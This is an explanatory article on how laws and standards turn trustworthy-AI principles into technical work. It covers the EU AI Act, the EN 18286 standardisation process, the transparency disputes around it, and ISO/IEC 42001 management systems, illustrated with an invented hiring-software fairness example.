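# How standards and regulations define the technical work behind trustworthy AI

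## What trustworthiness, standards and regulations mean here

Trustworthy AI is a common name for AI systems that people have good reason to rely on, because the systems are safe, fair and robust and someone is accountable for what they do. Words like these now appear in laws and guidelines in many countries. Most regulators have issued only ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The European Union chose binding rules instead, as the legal scholar Smuha recounts in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

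A law that requires a robust system still leaves engineers to work out which disturbances the system should withstand, how to test for them, and what result is good enough. Standards exist to settle such questions. They are documents in which experts agree on terms, methods and requirements, so that one organisation can do a piece of work and another can check it. Technical activities here are defined pieces of work that leave evidence about a system, such as a test, a risk analysis or a log.

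### Two accounts of trustworthiness

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write information technology standards through a joint committee. Their vocabulary *Trustworthiness* (ISO/IEC TS 5723, 2022) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Something is verifiable if people can measure it or demonstrate it with objective evidence. The committee lists fifteen characteristics as examples, including accuracy, privacy, robustness, safety, security, transparency and accountability, and notes that the relevant ones vary with the product and the sector. The definition applies to organisations, products, services and data.

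The definitions of robustness, safety and accuracy all depend on choices that somebody has to make. ISO/IEC took its definition of robustness from an earlier AI vocabulary, where a robust system kept up its performance under "any" circumstances, and changed "any" to "a variety of". A tester can't try every circumstance but can try a list of them, which somebody has to pick. Safety holds "under defined conditions", so somebody has to define the conditions. Accuracy means closeness to true values or to values "accepted as being true", and somebody has to decide which values to accept.

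European policy grew out of a different list. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, presented guidelines under which trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page gives the group's seven requirements, which come down to the following:

- people can make their own informed decisions and oversee the system
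- the system is safe and technically robust
- it protects privacy, and its data are well managed
- it is transparent
- it treats people fairly and does not discriminate
- it serves the well-being of society and the environment
- someone is accountable for it

Much of the European list overlaps with the ISO/IEC characteristics, but only the European list includes fairness and societal well-being. Fairness can still fall under the ISO/IEC definition, since its fifteen characteristics are only examples. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) start from that definition in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* and make fairness one of their eight evaluation dimensions.

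The more serious difference concerns whose expectations count. An employer who buys software to screen job applications may expect only that it saves time. If the employer is the only stakeholder, software that demonstrably saves time counts as trustworthy, whatever it does to applicants. The expert group avoided this problem by listing protections for everyone a system affects. But compliance with its list is hard to verify, because an instruction to avoid unfair bias does not specify what an auditor should measure. The group tried to make the list practical by adding assessment questions, which organisations tested in the second half of 2019. The final version, ALTAI, was published in July 2020 as a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers.

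Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* and found no generally accepted definition. Even an agreed list of properties would not end the difficulty, because the properties can conflict. Li, Qi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Trustworthy AI* that privacy can hinder detailed explanation, and that pursuing fairness can reduce accuracy for some groups. For technical work, the ISO/IEC definition is the more useful of the two because it makes evidence part of what trustworthiness means. It can be applied only once someone has settled who the stakeholders are and what they may expect.

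### Why nobody can audit fairness in the abstract

In an invented example, a firm sells software that screens job applications and proposes a shortlist. One of its clients receives 10,000 applications a year, 6,000 from group A and 4,000 from group B. Of these applicants, 1,400 in group A and 600 in group B are qualified for the job.

Suppose the software shortlists exactly the 2,000 qualified people, who make up 23.3% of group A and 15% of group B. An auditor who defines fairness as an equal chance for every qualified applicant would pass the software, because all of them reached the shortlist, but one who defines it as equal selection rates for the two groups would fail it. The firm could satisfy the second auditor by shortlisting 20% of each group, which is 1,200 people from group A and 800 from group B. At least 200 qualified people in group A would then lose their places, and at least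 200 unqualified people in group B would gain places.

Both auditors can count correctly and still disagree. Before either can audit anything, someone has to choose the measure, the data to compute it on, the largest acceptable gap and the record the firm must keep. Someone also has to decide what "qualified" means. The example gives the numbers, but a real employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done in the job.

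The ISO and IEC directives for drafting standards allow only requirements that people can verify objectively (ISO/IEC, 2021). They ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective, and "sufficiently fair" would fail for the same reason.

### Laws, standards, reports and frameworks

Documents about trustworthy AI differ in who issues them and what happens to an organisation that ignores them. A legislature makes a law, and public authorities enforce it. Under the AI Act, EU member states set the penalties, which can include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures.

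Many of the Act's duties concern high-risk AI systems, which are systems used for purposes the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights. Hiring is one of those purposes. In the examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page, a tool that scores and ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decision. A tool that only schedules interviews is exempt. The invented firm's software is like the ranking tool, so it is high-risk.

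The duties for such systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason lawmakers gave was that the standards meant to help providers comply were late. Systems already on the market when the duties take effect must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

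A formal standard is one that a recognised standards body approves after experts reach consensus. ISO/IEC state in their directives that a standard creates no obligation by itself, but a law or contract can create one by referring to it. A firm that ignores a standard may lose a customer without breaking any law. EU law adds an incentive called the presumption of conformity, under which authorities assume that a provider who follows certain European standards meets the legal requirements those standards cover.

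Some documents with an ISO number are not full International Standards. ISO and IEC publish a Technical Specification when the subject is still developing or when there is not yet enough agreement for an International Standard. It can contain requirements, and ISO collects feedback on it, aiming to turn it into a standard later. The trustworthiness vocabulary is a Technical Specification. A Technical Report only provides information, such as survey data or an account of the state of the art. Under the directives, it cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions, so no one can check a firm's claim to conform to one.

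Voluntary frameworks come from public agencies, international organisations and expert groups. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The European expert group's guidelines are another example. Ignoring a framework carries no penalty in itself, but a customer can make following it a condition of a contract.

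### What a requirement can be about

Some standards apply to an organisation and others to its products. A management system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, covers the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to direct and check its own work. A product standard covers the properties of what is sold, and a test method standard covers how to measure them. Certification of an organisation is weak evidence about any one product, since a well-run firm can still release a bad model. Raza and colleagues describe a similar split, in which governance frameworks typically lack a common set of operational metrics, while benchmark research supplies detailed metrics with little connection to governance.

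Requirements also differ in what they prescribe. A process requirement prescribes work, such as comparing the software's errors between groups before every release and recording the result. A performance requirement prescribes an outcome, such as a difference of no more than five percentage points between groups in the share of qualified applicants who reach the shortlist. A firm that makes every comparison and records a gap of forty points meets the process requirement but fails the performance requirement. However, someone has to justify the five-point limit in the performance requirement.

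The ISO/IEC directives favour requirements on how a product performs. In their example, a standard for tables should set tests of stability and strength rather than require four wooden legs, so that designers are free to find something better. Drafters should usually also leave out the manufacturing process and rely on tests of the finished product. The directives allow exceptions for products such as pressure vessels, where inspectors may need to check how the maker worked. Trained models are arguably another exception, because a test covers only a sample of the inputs a model will receive, and an inspector who looks at how the provider chose its data may find faults that the sample missed.

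Two further rules in the directives matter for AI. For a complex product, drafters may specify how to measure a property and require the supplier to state its own values, but ISO and IEC do not accept this for health and safety requirements. They also bar any requirement on a product's reliability or lifetime unless a known test can verify it in a reasonably short time. A requirement that screening software stay fair for five years would probably break this rule, and the natural substitute would be a requirement to measure fairness again every few months.

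The verb in each sentence of a standard determines how binding that sentence is. "Shall" marks a requirement, and an organisation that claims conformity has to meet every one. "Should" marks a recommendation, which means the drafters consider a course of action particularly suitable but don't rule out others. "May" marks permission. Drafters keep "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a national law or a law of nature. A firm can therefore disregard every "should" in a standard and still truthfully claim to conform.

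Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), who write for KAN, a German body concerned with occupational safety in standards, warn that judges and contractual partners could still decide that a firm knew a standard's non-binding content and had to observe it. The word "shall" in a statute binds everyone within the law's scope, but in a standard it binds only those who want to claim conformity.

### The life of a system and the people responsible

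Li and colleagues argue that people should establish and assess trustworthiness over the whole life of a system, from the first design to the last day of use, because a fault in one stage can undermine sound work in the others.

EU law divides the responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. In the invented example, the software firm is the provider and its client is the deployer. An employer that built a screening tool for its own recruiters and put it into service under its own name would be both.

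| Stage | Technical activity, with the hiring software as the case | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | State the intended purpose; analyse the risks to applicants | Provider |
| Data | Gather past applications; check their quality and which groups they cover | Provider |
| Training | Fit and tune the model; record versions and settings | Provider |
| Testing | Measure accuracy, robustness and gaps between groups on separate data | Provider |
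| Release | Assess conformity with the law; complete the technical documentation and instructions for use | Provider, in some cases with an independent assessor |
| Use | Oversee the shortlists; check input data; keep logs | Deployer |
| Use | Collect experience from clients and correct faults | Provider |
| Change | Decide whether the change calls for a new assessment; repeat the tests | Provider |
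| Retirement | Withdraw or recall the software | Provider |
| Retirement | Stop using the software; keep the logs for the required period | Deployer |

The management system and the audits of it run alongside all of these stages.

Several legal definitions mark the boundaries between the stages. Providers fit a model's parameters with training data, tune the learning process with validation data, and keep testing data for an independent check before release. After release, the Act treats a change as a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the first conformity assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The firm had its software assessed for recruitment, so adapting it to rank existing staff for promotion would be a substantial modification, but yearly retraining described in that assessment would not. At the end of a system's life, a withdrawal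 stops further supply, while a recall returns or disables the copies that clients already have.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The client must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the automatically generated logs that it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and tell applicants that it uses the system to help make decisions about them. Here too an auditor needs evidence that the work was done. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. Proof requires a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happened when the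 system behaved abnormally.

Because of this division of labour, the firm and the client know different things. The firm knows how it trained and tested the software but may never see the client's 10,000 applications. The client sees every application and shortlist but may understand little of the model. Its recruiters may notice that qualified people from group B keep missing the shortlist, which the firm's earlier tests will not show. The client therefore has to monitor the software in use. If it has reason to think the software presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

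## How a requirement in EU law becomes a usable standard

The AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but gives no figure that the invented firm could test its screening software against. Lawmakers left the figure out on purpose because, since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach, EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards bodies. For AI, the essential requirements are in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

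A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. For the AI Act, CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, are responsible for writing these standards. Both are private associations whose members are the national standards bodies.

### From a request to the Official Journal

The Commission begins with a standardisation request, which names the legal requirements the new standards should cover. It sent its first request on AI, M/593, in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. In June 2025 it replaced M/593 with M/613, which follows the final text. The Commission lists ten areas for the standards, from risk management to conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC must report on the work every six months, including on how they have helped small firms and civil society groups take part.

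Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts from companies, universities and civil society apply to join through their national standards bodies. The committee prefers to adopt an international standard where one fits the law. The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, unsuitable for Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 has a different aim and is based on a different idea of risk. JTC 21 therefore had to write a European standard for Article 17, EN 18286.

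European Commission officials attend the meetings as observers without a vote. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that seven officials were registered with the committee. It said they explain the law to the experts and point out problems early, but do not write any of the text.

A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft against a checklist. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern a product's design and properties rather than the competence or resources of the company behind it. That last criterion fits poorly with a quality management standard, which is about the company. The officials found problems with the requirements' level of detail, the drafts' structure and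 scope, and how the drafts related to each other.

Once a working group has finished a draft, the Commission comments again and the draft goes to public enquiry. Anyone with an interest can comment through a national standards body, and the national bodies vote. To pass, a draft needs votes from enough members representing enough of the population, so many small countries can't approve it alone. The experts then deal with the comments. Normally the national bodies hold a second vote, the formal vote, on the final text. CEN and CENELEC then ratify and publish the standard, and every national body must adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

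A published standard has no effect under the AI Act until the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which creates the presumption of conformity. The Commission first reviews the finished text against the Act and the request, and publishes the reference if it is satisfied. It has used outside consultants to review standards for many other laws, but decided to rely on its own staff for AI. The European Parliament and the member states can still object afterwards that a standard falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

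### What a citation gives a provider

The presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof. Without it, a firm has to convince an authority that its own methods satisfy the Act. If the firm follows a cited standard, the authority has to show that the software does not comply. The presumption can be rebutted, so an authority with contrary evidence can still act.

Providers do not have to use harmonised standards. But the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened its inquiry, points out that following them can in practice be the only way for a company to demonstrate compliance. Without a standard, a small firm would have to invent its own method for measuring robustness, justify it, and hope that an inspector agreed.

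The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. Each cited standard therefore has an Annex ZA, which links its clauses to articles of the Act. Suppose a logging standard had one clause on which events to record and another on file formats, and Annex ZA linked only the first to Article 12, the Act's article on logging. A firm would have to meet the first clause to get the presumption, and the second only if it also wanted to claim conformity with the whole standard. If the annex left out part of Article 12, the firm would have to show compliance with that part in some other way. This could happen with the international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970, which JTC 21 expects to support Article 12 "at least in part", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

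If the standards fail, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which are technical requirements that it issues itself and that also give a presumption of conformity. It may do so if no standards body accepts its request, or if the standards are late, do not comply with the request, or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard for the same requirements, and none expected within a reasonable time. Common specifications are more binding than standards because a provider who departs from them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

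The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) suggested that the Commission use its power to adopt common specifications to address safety and rights concerns that the harmonised standards miss. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, although the standards were late. It said it valued the consensus that a standards committee produces, and that it might fill the gaps with guidance. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that it found unsatisfactory. Common specifications would also require much of the same technical work, so they would not necessarily have arrived sooner.

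### EN 18286, the first standard to complete the route

EN 18286 covers the quality management system that a provider must have. CEN and CENELEC held the enquiry on the draft from late 2025 to the end of January 2026. The draft failed both voting criteria, because too few national members voted for it and those members represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry also drew 1,288 comments. That total is a poor measure of how serious the objections were, because a corrected word and an objection to a whole clause each count as one comment.

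The project editor proposed an answer to every comment, and the committee planned a five-day meeting in London in early March where experts could contest those answers. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The citation came about eight and a half months after the failed enquiry and three months after adoption.

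This history is evidence that the committee's experts cannot pass whatever they like. National bodies stopped a draft, and the experts had to answer more than a thousand comments before it could go forward. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the European consumer body ANEC, which had taken part from the beginning, welcomed the outcome as a stronger safeguard against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI.

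EN 18286 mainly helps a provider with Article 17, which is about how the company organises its work. It gives the invented firm no presumption that the software itself meets the Act's requirements on data or accuracy. CEN-CENELEC's announcement of the publication, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, therefore overstates the standard's effect when it says the standard "changes everything".

In the recitals of its standardisation request, the European Commission ties the presumption of conformity to the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. A provider should therefore check what EN 18286 covers, in the citing decision and Annex ZA, before relying on it.

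### Where the other standards stand

As of early December 2026, EN 18286 is the only one of the requested standards with a recorded citation. Four other drafts have become public. The enquiry on the international logging draft, ISO/IEC 24970, was due to end on 10 February 2026, according to ETUC. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for enquiry in a version dated May 2026. The logging part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and the cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), both have Slovenian editions dated 1 July 2026. Committee papers are confidential, so outsiders can follow the remaining drafts only through occasional reports. The table gives the latest publicly recorded step with a date for each area, and some drafts have probably advanced since.

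| Area of the request | Document | Latest dated step |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent out for enquiry, May 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Due to reach the Commission by 15 June 2026, before enquiry |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Slovenian draft edition, 1 July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Enquiry due to close on 10 February 2026 |
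| Transparency and human oversight | Part of prEN 18229-1 in February 2026 | No later step on record; by July the title of prEN 18229-1 named only logging |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Final working group text due to reach the Commission, February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Slovenian draft edition, 1 July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | A draft in the working group that also wrote EN 18286 | Still in drafting, February 2026 |

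The invented firm most needs to know how to measure bias, how accurate the software should be and what a recruiter needs in order to overrule it. None of the drafts on those subjects is recorded as adopted.

### Missed deadlines and the October 2025 shortcut

The first request gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, had already observed in 2024 that experts found it hard to agree even on which standards to write and what each should cover. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission was still pressing for the overdue standards at the committee's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025.

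By then the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC had taken emergency measures. At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, they asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. The boards also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if its enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measures exceptional and temporary, and gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for the standards.

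The weak point is that if a draft passes its enquiry and skips the vote, the experts deal with the comments only in the next version of the standard. CEN and CENELEC could then publish a text with faults that people had already reported, and the Commission could cite it before anyone had corrected them. A national body that voted yes hoping its comments would be taken up could not change its vote later. If the other drafts attract about as many comments as EN 18286, which received 1,288, a lot of criticism would have to wait for the next version.

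The small drafting group may also lean towards large organisations, even if nobody intends it, because experts who are already active tend to be those whose employers can pay for their time.

CEN and CENELEC answer that the enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders, and that the working groups still see each draft beforehand. The Commission's review before citation is a further safeguard. EN 18286 is some evidence that the enquiry is a real check, since the draft failed it, and a draft that fails the enquiry cannot skip the formal vote. Dropping that vote seems defensible for a draft with broad support and minor comments, but it is harder to defend for a standard on bias, where a reported fault could affect who gets a job.

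Under the original law, the duties for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Even on schedule, the shortcut would have come too late, in the fourth quarter of that year.

### Moving the legal dates

The Commission proposed postponing the duties on 19 November 2025, as part of a package to simplify digital rules (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council of the EU (2026) followed on 29 June. The European Union published the resulting Regulation 2026/1744 on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), six days before the original deadline. Until that last week, a careful provider had to keep preparing for duties that were then postponed.

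The Regulation gave providers of AI for hiring and the other listed uses sixteen more months, until December 2027, and providers of AI in regulated products twelve more, until August 2028.

The case for the delay starts with lawmakers' decision to keep the requirements general because standards would supply the detail. Had the duties applied in August 2026, every provider would have had to decide alone what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and authorities in different countries could have judged the same software differently. Providers would have paid to comply based on guesses, and perhaps paid again when the standards appeared. Small firms would have suffered most because they can least afford to develop and defend their own methods.

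However, the duties never depended on the standards. A harmonised standard is a voluntary way of showing compliance, and the firm could have documented its risks, tested for gaps between groups and kept logs without one. The Commission could have issued interim guidance, as it had suggested. The delay also affects people outside the standards system. At the invented client's 10,000 applications a year, about 13,300 people will apply during the extra sixteen months without the protection the original law would have given them. The exemption for software already on the market now covers another sixteen months of releases, which gives providers a reason to release early.

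The delay also creates an uncomfortable incentive. Companies that will bear the duties help write the standards, and they have now seen the legal deadline move because the standards were late. Nothing in the record shows that anyone deliberately slowed the work. Still, lawmakers would have a stronger case for the extra time if they had required something for the public in return, such as an early duty to publish test results.

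On balance, uncertainty justifies some delay for requirements that are hard to apply without an agreed method, such as robustness. It is a much weaker reason to delay logging or giving instructions to deployers, which a competent firm can do now, but lawmakers postponed all of these duties together.

Whether the new dates hold depends on the remaining drafts. If a draft takes as long as EN 18286 did to go from the end of its enquiry to citation, its enquiry must close by mid-March 2027 for it to be cited before 2 December 2027. That would leave providers no time to put the standard into practice, so the enquiry would need to close earlier.

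### Private experts and public law

Unlike standards for screw threads, AI standards involve decisions about people's rights. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that harmonised standards have a long history in product safety, but that before the AI Act nobody had used them to attest that a product respects fundamental rights. The Ombudsman similarly notes that the Commission's request requires CEN and CENELEC to make broad discretionary choices about the protection of rights as well as technical ones.

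How large a gap to allow between groups in the hiring example is such a choice. If a standard limited the gap to five percentage points, its writers would have decided how much unequal treatment applicants must accept. If it only told providers to choose a limit and record it, the provider would make that decision instead. The Commission's checklist favours requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices, but who writes a standard matters more as the standard becomes more exact.

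Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, argues that the wrong people are writing the standards. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) draws on public documents, social media and interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting. It concludes that Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Google are deeply involved in creating permissive standards that could seriously weaken the Act. By the group's count, reported by Euronews (2025), civil society made up 9% of the standards committee's members. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two.

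The Commission, by contrast, told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts in a spring 2025 survey. Both figures can be correct, because the Commission combined four groups and Corporate Europe Observatory singled out one. ETUC reports that 146 of the 195 people eligible for the survey answered it, and that the sample may not be representative. More than half of the respondents means at least 74 people, who would be only 38% of the committee if everyone who didn't answer worked in industry. "Independent" is also a loose category, since a consultant may have industry clients, and the complaint to the Ombudsman asked for consultants to disclose them.

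Head counts are a poor measure of influence, which depends on who has time to write text and attend meetings. EU law recognises four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standard-setting, and the Commission helps to fund them. On average, Small Business Standards receives about €1.65 million a year, the consumer group ANEC €1.37 million, the environmental group ECOS €833,000 and the trade union body ETUC €366,000. These sums have to cover their work on standards in every field.

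Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ANEC has experts in every working group, but ECOS appears only to monitor the AI work. The Commission concedes that such organisations still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* attributes the problem to the rules themselves, because the Act adds only a non-binding consultation of other stakeholders and large corporations can still dominate.

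The Commission defends industry's role in writing the standards on the grounds that companies have the necessary technical expertise and are the main users of the standards. Both are true, and they are good reasons to include industry experts, but they do not explain why the public should be unable to learn which company an expert works for.

Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint to the Ombudsman in July 2025 centred on this secrecy. The committee does not publish its minutes, and its code of conduct asks participants not to reveal who said what. On the committee's internal platform, even Commission officials can see only which national body appointed an expert. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) had already described transparency as a key principle of standard-setting, which the code of conduct requires participants to respect. In the same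 response, the Commission said it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it, a position the Ombudsman found hard to reconcile with the case law.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, although private bodies write them, and relied on the Commission to monitor the work in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, March 2024), two organisations had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards. The Court ruled that an overriding public interest required the Commission to disclose them, because people must have free access to the law.

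In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted that it must monitor drafting and check the result. But a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, so in the Commission's view neither the draft nor the minutes of expert meetings about it are law. The Commission also argued that releasing these papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In their own reply to the inquiry, CEN and CENELEC referred to their rule that working documents stay within the participating bodies. They said they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI work, through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

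The Commission also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude every company that sells AI. This is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest but a weak one to publishing members' affiliations, which would exclude nobody. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC.

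That business model includes selling the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the text of EN 18286, is a paid download. Since the Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October, its own reasoning implies that the standard is now part of EU law and that the Commission must release the text to anyone who asks. A rejected job applicant could therefore request a free copy to find out what the firm had promised to do. The judgment does not require CEN and CENELEC to stop selling it.

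The law is still unsettled on public access to documents from the drafting stage. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter asking for further talks, notes that the Court ruled on finished standards and took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. These documents would show how a contested clause came about, but once the standard is finished, no one can use them to change it.

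The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of a standard before approving it. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more open procedures and made a series of suggestions, which her office announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her finding does not settle whether private committees should be making these choices.

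On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed to replace the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation and cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, as The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports. The Commission would set clearer deadlines, and the law would clarify when the Commission may use common specifications. Other standards organisations could contribute, and companies could use interim results to support claims of conformity.

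Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which speaks for open-source interests. Adach says that it includes new transparency and inclusivity requirements, and that the old rules left the legal status of harmonised standards uncertain and adapted poorly to software. SMEunited, an association of small businesses, objects in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal risks limiting small firms' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation. BEUC, a consumer organisation, had earlier asked in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) for a more basic safeguard, a check that each new bill does not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies.

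Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal, so it will probably come too late for most of JTC 21's current drafts. Faster drafting alone would not have met the original timetable either, because four years from the first request in May 2023 ends in May 2027, nine months after the high-risk duties were first due to apply.

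## Management and quality systems for the organisation

A standard about the organisation, such as EN 18286, is useful even without an accuracy figure for the software, because the reliability of a test result depends on the work behind it. Someone at the invented hiring firm has to choose the test, keep the test data away from the developers and stop the release if the result is bad. A management system assigns these tasks in advance and produces records that show whether they were done.

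### What a firm has to do

Top management, the people who direct the organisation at the highest level, first adopts a policy. The hiring firm's policy might be to release no version until someone has compared its errors across groups. Management then assigns the work. One person runs the comparison, and another, whose bonus does not depend on sales, decides whether to release the version.

These people have to be competent. CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of EN 18286 defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". By that definition, a comparison an employee has done correctly is better evidence of competence than a certificate from a statistics course.

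Document control ensures that everyone works from the current procedure and that old versions remain available, so an auditor can find out which test applied to software the firm released two years ago. Supplier control covers what the firm buys. If its software uses another company's language model to read CVs, the firm needs to hear about changes to that model before they affect its clients' shortlists.

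Audits check whether people follow the procedures. An audit must be independent, so the employee who runs the comparisons should not audit them. As ISO's *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* explains, an internal audit is a first-party audit, while second- and third-party audits are external. A client that audits its supplier carries out a second-party audit. Only a third-party audit, by an outside body, can lead to a certificate.

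All this work forms a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. Suppose the hiring firm plans to compare errors between groups before each of the year's twelve releases. It ships the releases, and at the end of the year its internal auditor finds only nine of the twelve comparisons.

Running the three missing comparisons would complete the records, but the firm also needs a corrective action, which removes the cause of a fault so that it does not happen again. The auditor learns that all three releases were urgent fixes, which developers could ship without approval. The firm therefore changes its release tool to block any version without a stored comparison. A year later, the auditor checks whether the change worked.

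This cycle keeps a firm consistent with its own objectives, but those objectives can be bad. For example, a firm can follow the cycle correctly for ten years while comparing the wrong groups. Much therefore depends on where the objectives come from.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its list of controls

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 for organisations that develop, provide or use AI, so both the hiring firm and its client could adopt it. The requirements, in clauses 4 to 10, cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Other ISO management standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality, have the same main headings, so a firm can run several of them as one system.

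Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures for dealing with AI risks, in nine groups:

- policies
- internal organisation
- resources
- assessment of impacts
- the system's life cycle
- data
- information for users and others
- use of AI systems
- suppliers and customers

A firm does not have to apply all 38 controls in Annex A. It assesses its risks, decides which controls it needs, and then compares its choice with Annex A to make sure it has overlooked nothing. It can also add controls of its own. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which gives a reason for including or leaving out each control. If the hiring firm sells AI but uses none itself, it could leave out the controls on use and say why.

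This flexibility lets a start-up and a bank follow the same standard, but it makes their certificates hard to compare, because two certified firms may have adopted quite different controls. A firm can also limit its management system to some departments or products. A client should therefore ask to see the statement of applicability and check that the certificate's scope includes the software it wants to buy.

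The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* observes that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations using AI, while the AI Act is about risks to individuals. For example, if the software wrongly rejects 200 qualified people a year, that may cost the hiring firm nothing, because its client still fills every vacancy.

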